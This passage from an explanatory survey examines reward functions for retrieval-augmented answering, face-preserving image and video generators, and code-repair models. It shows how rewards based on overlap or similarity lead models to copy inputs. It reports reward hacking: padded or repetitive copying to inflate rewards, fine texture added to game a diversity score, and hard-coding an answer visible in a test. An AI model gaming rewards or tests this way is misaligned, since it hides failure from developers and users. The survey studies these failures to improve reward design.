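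Both overlap terms were necessary. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 70.2% with the accuracy reward alone, 61.9% with the evidence bonus added, and 74.8% with full GEAR, which includes both the bonus and the penalty. On shorter texts, adding only the penalty also lowered the score, from 78.5% to 72.0%. Without the bonus, the penalty also discourages the model from using the evidence.

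### Rewarding what the evidence makes more probable

*CTRL-RAG* uses the model's own probabilities instead of matching words. It compares how probable an answer y is with all the documents and with one supporting document removed:

G = log P(y | question, all documents) − log P(y | question, documents without d)

Here d is the supporting document whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. The reward is G/√T if G exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, where T is the answer's length in tokens.

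Suppose a model copies a 16-token sentence from d. It gives each token a probability of 0.9 with d present and 0.3 without it. Each token contributes ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10, so the reward is 16 × 1.10/4 = 4.4. If the probabilities for a paraphrase of the same length are 0.5 and 0.25, its reward is 16 × 0.69/4 = 2.8. These figures are invented, but copying would probably earn more reward than paraphrasing in practice too.

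Longer copies can also earn more. If the gain per token stays at g, the reward for copying T tokens is gT/√T = g√T, so a 64-token quotation earns twice as much as a 16-token one. Repeating the same sentence should earn much less, because its first appearance makes the second predictable even without the document.

In an example from *CTRL-RAG*, words from supporting documents received high rewards, and the paper warns that a model could inflate its reward by repeating document content. Without a length adjustment, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that ran into the token limit. Dividing the reward by the answer's length, T, hindered learning, while dividing by √T let answers grow and then level off. *CTRL-RAG* also left out the KL penalty because it conflicted with this reward, which removed one restraint on the model's drift toward copying.

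The full method scales the rewards for each question to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them by accuracy, so a wrong answer earns nothing. Copying can still be rewarded, because the accuracy test only checks whether the response contains the expected answer's exact wording. A copied passage that contains those words passes, and it may also earn a high probability-based reward. Authored-Sentence Credit would give the copied sentences zero.

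With this combined reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 85.0% across seven benchmarks when it reasoned before answering, compared with 83.6% after training for accuracy alone. On PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory, it scored 89.4%, compared with 86.7%. The PRGB result is good evidence that the model made better use of the documents, but it doesn't show whether the model explained their content in its own words or quoted more of it.

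## Image generators scored on likeness to an input photo

Copying can also raise an image generator's score. A user might supply a portrait of a woman with a neutral expression and the prompt "laughing on a beach at sunset." A good result shows the same woman laughing on the beach, in sunset light. But if the score measures only how closely the generated face resembles the one in the portrait, a model can score higher by reproducing the original face, including its neutral expression.

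### Face embeddings and cosine similarity

A face-recognition network converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and different lists for different people. ArcFace, which several of the systems below use, produces 512 numbers per face. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

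Sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Developers often use general-purpose image embeddings to score likeness for pets, products and other subjects. These commonly come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or DINO, which learned from pictures alone. The embeddings reflect the whole picture, so a copied background can raise the score too.

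Existing face embeddings depend on head angle, expression, makeup and lighting as well as identity, so two different photos of the same person rarely have a similarity close to 1. An exact copy of the input photo always scores 1. Any change requested in the prompt therefore tends to lower the score, even if the model draws it perfectly.

### The copy-paste score

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, measured how far image generators go beyond natural likeness. Their benchmark, MultiID-Bench, has 435 test cases with one to four people each. The generator receives one input photo of each person and a prompt describing another real photo of the same people. That other photo is the target, and the generator does not receive it.

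In the single-person cases, the input photo and the target photo, which was another real photo of the same person, had an average similarity of 0.521. Ten of the 14 models that the researchers compared with their own produced faces more similar to the input than the target photo was. The table shows some of the results.

| Single-person cases | Likeness to input | Likeness to target | Copy-paste score |
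|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| PuLID | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.409 | 0.324 | 0.093 |
| Exact copy of the input | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |
| The target photo itself | 0.521 | 1.000 | −0.999 |

The copy-paste score in the last column shows whether a generated face is closer to the input or to the target. It first converts each similarity to an angle, θ = arccos(Sim), and then calculates

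copy-paste score = (θ_target − θ_input) / θ_between

Here θ_target and θ_input are the angles from the generated face to the target and to the input, and θ_between is the angle between the input and the target. By the triangle inequality, the numerator cannot exceed θ_between in absolute value, so the score runs from −1 (the output matches the target) to 1 (it matches the input). A third real photo of the person would probably score near zero on average, because there is no reason for it to be closer to one than to the other.

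For InstantID, the averages in the table give angles of 62.4° to the target and 42.8° to the input, and the two photos are 58.6° apart, so the score is (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6 = 0.334. For WithAnyone, the researchers' own model, the angles are 62.6° and 54.7°, so the score is (62.6 − 54.7)/58.6 = 0.135. The reported scores are slightly higher, at 0.337 and 0.144. A likely reason is that the benchmark scores each image before averaging, while the calculations here apply the formula to averages. The researchers also averaged similarities from three face-recognition networks.

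The two models' images are almost equally close to the target, but InstantID's are about 12 degrees closer to the input. This extra likeness to the input hardly helped them resemble the person in another photo.

Xu and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly reported only likeness to the input, which rewards copying. They instead use likeness to the target as their main measure. This lowers the score of an exact copy from 1 to 0.521, which is still higher than any model's score. A developer who scored outputs only against the target photo would therefore still reward copying, as long as a copy resembles the target more closely than the new views of a face that models draw.

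The copy-paste score can't replace a likeness measure either. A face that resembles neither photo is about equally far from both, so it scores near zero. Qwen-Image-Edit's score of 0.093 partly reflects a weak likeness to the person. The researchers therefore ranked models on copying only if their likeness to the target exceeded 0.40 in the single-person cases or 0.35 in the others.

Training data can also lower the copy-paste score. In cases with three or four people, GPT-4o had a copy-paste score of 0.048 and the highest likeness to the target, at 0.445. Many of these photos came from television series that may have been in its training data. In one case it drew a character from the series who was not in any of the input photos. Xu and colleagues regard the low score as evidence that their measure works, since a model can draw a face it was trained on without copying the photo. But this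 would not help a user whose face is not in the training data.

People's judgments agreed moderately with the copy-paste score. Ten participants ranked the outputs of five methods in 230 groups of images, and their rankings for copying had a correlation of 0.44 with the automatic rankings. For likeness, the correlation was 0.33. The participants also ranked WithAnyone first for following the prompt, but an automatic measure based on CLIP placed it below nine of the 14 other models in the single-person cases. The researchers caution that such scores don't always match human perception.

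### Training on different photos of the same person

Much of the copying comes from ordinary training rather than from a reward. Developers often crop a face from a photo and train the generator to reproduce the whole photo from the crop. The input face and the target face are the same picture, so copying the face produces the correct output. This training does little to teach the model how the person looks from another angle.

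One remedy is to train on pairs of different photos of the same person, but few large collections have several photos of each person. Xu and colleagues built one by collecting about a million photos of some 3,000 celebrities, an average of 400 each, and using face recognition to find the same people in 500,000 group photos. They added 1.5 million group photos without matched portraits, which can be used only for reconstruction.

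*WithAnyone*, accepted at ICLR 2026, presents its model's training as a way to reduce copying without losing likeness. The training began with 60,000 steps of reconstruction. In half the examples over the next 30,000 steps, the input and target were different photos of the same person. Copying the input no longer reproduced the target in these examples, so the model had to rely on features the two photos shared. A final 10,000 steps improved image quality and the handling of artistic styles.

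The researchers also added two losses, quantities that training tries to reduce. One is 1 − Sim(g, t), where g is the generated face and t is the target face. To compare the same parts of both faces, the system takes the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the target, because it can't locate them reliably in a half-finished image.

The other is a contrastive loss, which draws the output toward one face and away from others:

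loss = −log [ exp(Sim(g, r)/τ) / Σ exp(Sim(g, n_j)/τ) ]

Here r is a photo of the same person, each n_j is a face of someone else, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The formula can be rewritten as

loss = −Sim(g, r)/τ + log Σ exp(Sim(g, n_j)/τ)

The first term keeps falling until the generated face matches r completely. The main text describes r as a reference photo, the kind the model receives as input, so this loss still draws the output toward an input photo. The appendix, however, describes the target as the photo to be matched, in which case the loss draws the output toward the target.

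To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions without it. The results below are for cases with two people.

| Version of WithAnyone | Likeness to input | Likeness to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.161 |
| Without training on different photos | 0.625 | 0.406 | 0.239 |
| Face positions taken from the output | 0.549 | 0.385 | 0.175 |
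| Contrastive loss with few other faces | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.074 |
| Trained only on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits | 0.246 | 0.224 | 0.027 |

Training on different photos reduced copying by about a third and left likeness to the target unchanged. This is good evidence that much of the original likeness to the input was unnecessary.

The contrastive loss instead increased copying. Comparing against 4,096 faces of other people rather than 63 raised likeness to the target from 0.368 to 0.405, but more than doubled the copy-paste score. The full method therefore combines this loss with a part that reduces copying. The version trained on FFHQ has the lowest copy-paste score in the table only because its faces barely resemble the people they are supposed to show.

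*AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) found that training with different photos of the same person is not enough without a direct measure of likeness. The method places several people at chosen positions in one image. During training, Yuan gradually increased the chance of replacing an input face with another photo of the same person, up to 50%. Yuan also blurred the input faces and changed their colors to make copying pixels less useful. The results on MultiID-Bench cases with three or four people were as follows.

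| AnyPhoto training | Likeness to input | Likeness to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| With replaced and degraded input faces | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| With a face-similarity loss as well | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

Replacing and degrading the input faces nearly eliminated copying, but the model also lost most of the likeness. Training on reconstruction gives a model little guidance about which features identify the same person in different photos. The face-similarity loss supplied that guidance, and likeness to the target roughly doubled. According to the paper's formula, this loss compares the output with the original face from the training image, while the model receives the replacement. A likeness score can therefore improve a model without bringing back most of the copying if it compares the output with a different photo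 from the one the model receives.

When prompted for a line drawing, the version trained only on reconstruction left the face looking like a photo pasted into the picture. It still had the highest likeness to the target of the three versions, at 0.494.

### UMO and the effect of a likeness reward

UMO has the highest copy-paste score among the single-person results, 0.359, and its developers trained it on a likeness reward. In *UMO* (2025), Cheng, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance trained one version of UMO from each of two existing generators, UNO and OmniGen2. For a single person, the reward was the cosine similarity between the generated face and the face in the input photo.

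When an image includes several people, a model can also mix up their faces. The UMO reward therefore matches generated faces to input faces in the way that gives the highest total similarity. It adds the similarities of matched pairs, subtracts those of all other pairs and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose two generated faces have similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the right people, and 0.2 and 0.3 to the wrong ones. The reward is (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3)/4 = 0.20. If the two input faces have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, pasting both into the image would give a reward of (1 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.45. Subtracting the wrong pairs discourages mixing people up but doesn't discourage copying.

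Xu and colleagues do not state which version of UMO they tested. This matters little for the comparison, because the two base models had nearly identical copy-paste scores.

| Single-person cases | Likeness to input | Likeness to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |

Part of the improvement is real, since likeness to the target also rose. But likeness to the input rose about twice as much as likeness to the target when measured from UNO's level, and almost three times as much when measured from OmniGen2's. The copy-paste score was about two and a half times that of either base model.

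The reward is the most likely cause of UMO's copying. When Cheng and colleagues trained UNO on the same images without the reward, its face similarity in scenes with several subjects rose only from 31.8 to 33.9 out of 100. With the single-face reward it reached 65.2, and with the matching reward 69.1. They compared faces only with the input photos, so their tests could not distinguish a better likeness from a closer copy. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that UMO copies because it receives a compressed version of the input photo's pixels. That may make copying easier, but UNO receives photos the same way and copied far less.

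It is less clear whether the reward made UMO worse at following prompts. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a vision-language model rated UMO's prompt following at 6.56 out of 10, compared with 7.22 for UNO and 8.64 for OmniGen2. But participants in a survey by Cheng and colleagues ranked UMO above both base models for following the prompt. The two evaluations used different prompts and judges.

### Faces that stop moving in generated video

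A video model that copies its input photo too closely can leave the person's face frozen. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, studied models that turn a photo into a short video, with the photo as the first frame. The face often looks less like the photo as the person moves. Rewarding likeness to the photo would reduce this change, but would also encourage the model to keep the first frame's expression.

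The researchers instead compared each generated frame with every frame of a real video that starts from the same photo, and averaged the similarities. Copying one frame then no longer gets the highest reward. Suppose the real video has two frames whose faces have a similarity of 0.52, about the same as the input and target photos in MultiID-Bench. Copying either face gets a reward of (1 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76. A face whose embedding lies halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + 0.52)/2) = 0.87 to each, so it gets a reward of 0.87. The reward is highest for features that the frames share, which are more likely to belong to the person than to one expression.

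They also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. To detect frozen faces, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, whether each video was too rigidly consistent with its first frame. The table shows results for Wan 2.2, an openly available video model, on 600 scenes, where likeness means similarity to the input photo.

| Training of Wan 2.2 | Likeness to input | Videos judged too rigid |
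|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 7% |
| Full method | 0.694 | 10% |
| Comparison with varied frames removed | 0.739 | 52% |
| KL penalty removed | 0.754 | 58% |

The full method kept about two-thirds of the highest gain in likeness and produced only slightly more rigid videos than the original model. Removing either safeguard left more than half the videos too rigid. The comparison with varied frames still has a single best embedding, so without the KL penalty a model can move too far toward it.

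With the penalty at a tenth of its chosen strength, 52% of videos were too rigid. At ten times the chosen strength, 9% were too rigid, almost the same as with the full method, but likeness fell to 0.637. Shen and colleagues found no side effect comparable to the extra refusals in the retrieval experiments by Pham and colleagues. A separate measure of motion barely changed, from 19.45 to 19.17. In ratings by 96 volunteers, the full method was better than the original at preserving identity and about equal to it in visual quality, prompt following and movement.

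The figures for rigid videos come from a single automatic judge, whose instructions described the expected fault in detail. The wording of those instructions alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 10% versus 52%, but the difference between 7% and 10% may not mean much.

### Likeness as a condition to meet

Another way to discourage copying is to reward other qualities along with likeness. In *PSR*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to combine several animals or objects in one picture. Their likeness reward finds each subject in the input and output, crops away the background and compares the DINO embeddings. They report that this reward alone tends to cause copying, but they support this with example images, not a measurement. Their full reward weights likeness at 0.4, prompt following at 0.4 and visual appeal at 0.2. With all three, likeness rose from 0.559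 to 0.673 and prompt following from 0.712 to 0.783.

A weighted sum of the rewards still rises with likeness, even when the likeness comes from copying the pose. It discourages copying only if copying lowers the other weighted terms by more than it raises the likeness term. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach and doesn't mention its pose, a dog pasted from the input photo may score well on all three rewards.

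In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore set a minimum likeness to the input. Once an image meets it, the reward depends only on how much the subject's arrangement has changed. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, with a version of GRPO adapted to image generation.

The likeness measure, visual matching, compares small regions of the input photo and the generated image. For example, it matches part of a dog's ear in one with the same part in the other, wherever the ear appears. The score is the share of matched regions that look alike. This measure tolerates changes in pose better than a comparison of whole images, but a copy of the input photo can still score highest.

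Their measure of structural diversity is based on the similarities among regions within an image. In a photo of a sitting dog, for example, these similarities form a pattern that depends on where the head, legs and background are. A program calculates this pattern for the input photo and the generated image, then finds the correlation ρ between the two patterns. Structural diversity is 1 − ρ, so an exact copy scores zero.

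With V for visual matching and D for structural diversity, the reward is

R = D, if V ≥ 0.5

R = D − 5 × (0.5 − V)², if V < 0.5

The following invented images show the difference from an equally weighted average.

| Generated image | V | D | Average of V and D | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the input dog | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Same dog in a new pose | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
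| Slightly altered dog in a new pose | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Different dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The near-copy ranks first under the average and last under the threshold reward. But the threshold is soft, so the slightly altered dog, which misses it by 0.05, loses only 0.0125 and scores higher than the correct dog. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so larger departures lose much more.

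If all the images generated from a prompt pass the threshold, only structural diversity determines which ones GRPO makes more probable. Under a weighted sum, a near-copy could still get the highest reward because of its higher likeness. None of the several weighted sums the researchers tried increased both the share of images that preserved identity and the diversity among those images.

The full method trains the model for 3,200 steps on structural diversity alone, then for another 3,200 steps with the threshold. The researchers tested it on 150 subjects with nine prompts each. They also trained versions on each reward alone.

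| Training of FLUX.1 Kontext | Visual matching | Structural diversity | Overlap of outlines | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.694 | 0.283 |
| Likeness reward alone | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.757 | 0.278 |
| Diversity reward alone | 0.562 | 0.704 | 0.634 | 0.287 |
| Diversity with likeness threshold | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.279 |

The likeness reward alone made the generated subjects look more like the input, but also made their arrangement more similar. Some images kept the original photo's visual style when the prompt asked for another. The diversity reward alone had the opposite effect, because a model can increase structural diversity by drawing a different subject.

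With the threshold, both measures ended slightly higher than they started, visual matching by 0.009 and structural diversity by 0.030. A version of the diversity measure based on DINO, which the training did not use, rose by a similar proportion, from 0.433 to 0.453. But the overlap between the outlines of the input and output subjects did not change, and prompt following fell slightly. The threshold seems to have prevented the large losses that came with either reward alone, but it improved the original model only a little.

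The model could also exploit the diversity reward. When it was calculated at full resolution, the model raised it by adding fine texture to the image instead of changing the subject's pose. Averaging neighboring regions before the calculation suppressed most of this texture. *DivRL* describes the texture as a form of reward hacking, so replacing a reward for likeness with one for difference did not eliminate hacking.

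### Near-perfect scores from pasted images

Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025) also tried to improve the likeness measure in *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK*, because they were concerned that common measures accept the wrong individual. In one example, a generated zebra had almost perfect CLIP and DINO similarity to the input photo because the layout and background were nearly the same, but its stripes were those of a different animal.

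The method compares the generated image with a gallery of photos of similar-looking subjects, such as ten zebras with about ten photos each. The gallery does not include the input photo. A program ranks the photos by similarity to the generated image, where possible using an embedding specialized for telling such subjects apart. The score is high if photos of the correct zebra come first.

The score for one image is its average precision. For each position where a correct photo appears, the program calculates the share of photos up to that point that are correct. It then averages these shares. If three correct photos appear in positions 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. With specialized embeddings, real photos averaged between 0.80 and 0.84 on collections of animals, birds and cars.

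Ranking against similar subjects makes it harder for a generic zebra to score well, but it does not discourage copying. A zebra pasted from the input has exactly the right stripes, so photos of the correct animal rank first. Kilrain and colleagues found that images with pasted subjects could get almost perfect scores. They advise against using their ranking alone and suggest combining it with other measures, such as whether the image follows the prompt.

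If a user asks for a running zebra and the generator pastes in the zebra from the input photo unchanged, a prompt-following measure can catch the mistake. It can't catch copying when the user asked only for a new background, but then copying the animal may be exactly what the user wants. A seller who needs a product photo in a new setting, for example, would usually want the product left unchanged. WithAnyone has an optional second image encoder for users who want to keep details such as a hairstyle or accessories. Increasing its weight raises both likeness to the input and the amount of copying, so users can choose how much of the photo to preserve.

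## Code models rewarded for resembling a known solution

In bug fixing, copying the input already brings a model close to the target, because the corrected program may differ from the faulty one by a single line. This invented Java function should return the last number in a list, but it asks for the number one place past the end:

```
int last(int[] a) { return a[a.length]; }
```

The known fix, which is the target here, changes `a.length` to `a.length - 1`.

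### What unchanged code scores

Researchers often measure the resemblance with BLEU, a score from machine translation. It splits both texts into tokens, which in code are names, numbers and symbols, and looks at sequences of one to four tokens. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the output's sequences of each length that also occur in the target, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the target, in which case it is exp(1 − target length / output length). The faulty function has 18 tokens and the corrected one has 20. If a model returns the faulty function unchanged, the four shares are 18/18, 16/17, 14/16 and 12/15, and B is 0.89. BLEU is then 0.81, usually written as 81. A correct fix that first stores the length in a variable, `int n = a.length; return a[n - 1];`, scores only 56.

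The same thing happens on real bugs. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of coding benchmarks, includes Java functions that developers had corrected on GitHub, and reports the score a model would get by returning the faulty code unchanged. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) reports the same baseline for edits programmers made after a reviewer's comments. In the table, exact match is the share of outputs identical to the target.

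| Task | BLEU, input unchanged | BLEU, best trained model | Exact match, unchanged | Exact match, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, up to 50 tokens | 78.1 | 77.4 | 0% | 16.4% |
| Bug fixes, 51 to 100 tokens | 90.9 | 91.1 | 0% | 5.2% |
| Edits after code review | 58.8 | 82.6 | 0% | 30.3% |
| Translation from Java to C# | 18.5 | 79.9 | 0% | 59.0% |

On the shorter functions, returning the code unchanged gets a higher BLEU score than all three trained models, even though one of them, CodeBERT, produced the exact fix for about one function in six. The advantage of copying depends on how much the input resembles the target. Java and C# versions of a function share much less text, so returning the Java code scores low.

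A BLEU score of 80 therefore means little without knowing what the unchanged code would score. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) recommends this comparison but found it in none of the articles it surveyed. It could conclude only that the models' BLEU scores, mostly between 70 and 80, were consistent with one another. *CodeXGLUE* instead ranks repair models by exact match. Copying the input then scores zero, but so does a correct fix that differs from the target, such as the version with the extra variable.

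*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) describes CodeBLEU as the most common similarity measure for code. CodeBLEU adds three comparisons to BLEU. One is a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the language's keywords. The others compare the programs' syntax trees and their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. In *CodeBLEU* (2020), the combined score correlated at 0.979 with human ratings of corrected code, compared with 0.923 for BLEU.

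These additions do little to penalize copying, because code with a small bug shares most of its syntax tree and data flow with the fixed version. In the example, subtracting 1 does not change where any variable gets its value, so the data-flow match would be perfect. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) warns that a plain copy can score higher on both BLEU and CodeBLEU without fixing anything, and it uses exact match as its main measure.

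### Copying code from Stack Overflow questions

Models also copy when they write new code. Orlanski and Gittens (2021), in *Reading StackOverflow Encourages Cheating*, trained BART to write short Python snippets that answer programming questions from Stack Overflow. One version received only a one-line description of what the asker wanted. Others also received the question's text, with or without its code.

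To measure copying, they compared each output with the question and subtracted the similarity between the question and the target:

cheating = average of [m(output, question) − m(target, question)]

Here m is a similarity score, which in the table is the fraction of three-token sequences in common. A good answer often has to repeat names from the question, and the subtraction corrects for that. A positive result means the model's snippets share more with the questions than the known answers do.

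| Input | BLEU against the target | "Cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 26.2 | −6.9 |
| Description and question | 34.4 | 13.4 |
| Description and question without its code | 27.7 | −5.1 |
| Description and question without its prose | 34.1 | 12.3 |

The code in the questions accounts for most of the gain in BLEU and nearly all of the copying. The cheating figures come from a single run, but the differences are large. The measure averages positive and negative differences, so a model that copied too much from some questions and too little from others could score near zero.

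"Cheating" is a harsh word for copying text that the researchers supplied, and some of the copied code worked. One asker wanted a cleaner way to multiply a matrix by a three-dimensional array than `P.dot(T).transpose(1, 0, 2)`, which already gave the right result. The model returned the same expression. This answer would pass a test of its output, although it gave the asker nothing new. Its BLEU score would be low because the target used a different function.

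### SWE-RL and rewards for similar patches

The scores above are used only to rank models, but *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta, used one as a training reward. The researchers collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from GitHub. Each training example gave the model an issue describing a bug and the full contents of the relevant files. The target was the patch that the project's developers had accepted.

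The files included some that the developers had left alone. In earlier experiments without them, the model learned to edit every file it received.

The model reasons about the bug and writes its edits, which a program converts into a patch. A badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1. Any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python tool, which repeatedly looks for the longest stretch of text that the two patches share:

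similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the shared stretches, and T is the total number of characters in both patches. Comparing patches is better than comparing whole files, because a model that changes nothing produces an empty patch, which shares nothing with the real one. But the score still rewards similar text, whether or not the code works. The next table applies both scores to the invented function. The patches consist of the deleted line and its replacement.

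| Output | Works? | BLEU on the whole function | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return a[a.length];` (unchanged) | No | 81 | 0 |
| `return a[a.length + 1];` | No | 86 | 0.98 |
| `int n = a.length; return a[n - 1];` | Yes | 56 | 0.75 |
| `return a[a.length - 1];` (target) | Yes | 100 | 1.00 |

The second output makes the bug worse but differs from the target by one character. If GRPO, the method Wei and colleagues used, compared it with the third output, training would favor the broken fix. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

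They also trained a version that earned 1 for an exact match with the real patch, −1 for a badly formatted answer, and 0 for anything else. It repaired fewer bugs. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because developers can fix the same bug in many ways and the model almost never reproduced the exact patch. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from an issue if all 16 sampled patches score zero. The exact-match version still learned to format its answers, probably because of the −1 penalty. With partial credit, some patches in a group nearly always score higher than others, so the model can learn even when none is perfect.

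Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had checked. A patch counts as a solution if the project's tests pass. In one setup, they supplied the right files and allowed one attempt.

| Model | Correctly formatted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised training | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

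Much of the improvement over the original model comes from formatting, but formatting doesn't explain the five-point lead over supervised training, so the model seems to have also learned something about repair from the similarity reward. The model improved at tasks with no patch to resemble, too. On HumanEval+, a benchmark that tests short functions written by the model, its score rose from 76.2 to 79.9, while supervised training lowered the score to 73.2.

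SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the issues by generating 500 candidate patches for each and using tests to help choose among them. This was the best result reported by February 2025 for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. With 20 candidates per issue, it solved 33.6%. By December 2025, a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) had solved 43.1% with a single patch per issue.

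### Later comparisons of similarity rewards

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Satori-SWE*, found much less benefit from the same kind of reward. They started with a 32-billion-parameter model that had already received supervised training on patches, and compared three rewards for reinforcement learning. The model solved 137 of the 500 issues before reinforcement learning, and 140.7 on average after it was trained with the string-matching reward from SWE-RL. It solved 171 when the reward came from a model trained to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, and 179.3 when both rewards were used.

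String matching mainly reduced syntax errors. It raised the number of patches with valid syntax from 427 to 478, while the learned reward alone lowered the number to 404. This difference probably explains why combining the two rewards worked best. Zeng and colleagues conclude that string matching did not improve the model's reasoning, though they infer this from the number of solved issues and did not examine the reasoning.

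The two studies are compatible if similarity rewards help most when a model still has basic habits to learn. Llama-3.3 rarely produced a usable patch before SWE-RL, whereas Zeng and colleagues' model usually did. But the studies also differed in model, amount of data and training task. Zeng and colleagues trained their model to improve on earlier patches included in its input, so their result doesn't show that SWE-RL's reward can teach nothing beyond formatting.

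*Nemotron-Cascade* compared two rewards, text similarity and a semantic score. The semantic score was the probability that another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, assigned to "yes" when asked whether the two patches were similar in meaning. The researchers also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that a 14-billion-parameter model solved, averaged over four attempts per issue.

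| Reward | Right files supplied | Four files found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic score | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic score, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The paper concludes that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, because removing those rewards helped, but that the semantic score remains useful at low values. The evidence is thin, since the cutoff improved results by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one or two issues out of 500. The semantic score's lead of 1.1 points with automatically found files is somewhat more convincing. With the right files supplied, text similarity added 0.9 points, close to the 0.7 that string matching added for Zeng and colleagues.

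A cutoff also can't help when a broken patch looks almost identical to the real one. The wrong fix in the invented example has a similarity of 0.98. A semantic score could reflect the mistake, but only if the model that computes it accounts for what the change does.

The reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* is zero for code returned unchanged and −1 for a patch that the program can't parse. Returning the code unchanged therefore scores higher than a malformed patch, but it is rarely the best choice. If one attempt in ten is malformed and the others earn 0.2 on average, attempting a patch earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 on average, which is still more than zero. In the retrieval experiments by Pham and colleagues, by contrast, a refusal could earn the full reward.

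Other researchers also reward structural similarity. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) trains a model to fix security flaws, using a reward that combines BLEU, syntax-tree similarity and similarity in data and control flow. This gives a patch with the same structure as the known patch but different wording more credit than BLEU alone would give. But the reward still compares each patch with only one known patch, so a correct patch with a different structure loses reward.

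### Rewards from running tests

The obvious alternative is to run the code and reward it for passing tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming and recommends test results as the main reward whenever tests are available. The researchers warn that textual overlap does not guarantee that code is correct or secure. Both correct fixes in the table above would pass a test, while the unchanged function and the version with `+ 1` would fail.

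The main reason to use similarity anyway is that testing is slow and laborious. To test a patch for a real project, a developer has to set up the project's software environment and run it, often for many patches at once. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, this limited earlier work to about 10,000 training examples. When Zeng and colleagues chose among ten candidate patches, tests took 92.8 seconds per issue, while a reward model took 18.1. Masud and colleagues say that reliable tests for security flaws often don't exist.

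Test rewards can also be as sparse as exact match. On programming-contest problems, *Nemotron-Cascade* gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers left out problems that a strong model failed in all eight attempts and those that a weaker model always solved, because neither kind is likely to give GRPO much to compare.

A model can also pass tests without solving the problem. Suppose the only test for the invented function gives it the list 3, 5, 8 and expects 8. The line `return 8;` passes and earns the full reward. If the model can see the test, it has copied the answer from its input, much as a summarizer copies a sentence. Adding patch similarity to the reward would not prevent this. By the formula above, the `return 8;` patch has a similarity of 0.79, slightly higher than the correct fix with the extra variable, because it deletes the same faulty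 line and adds little.

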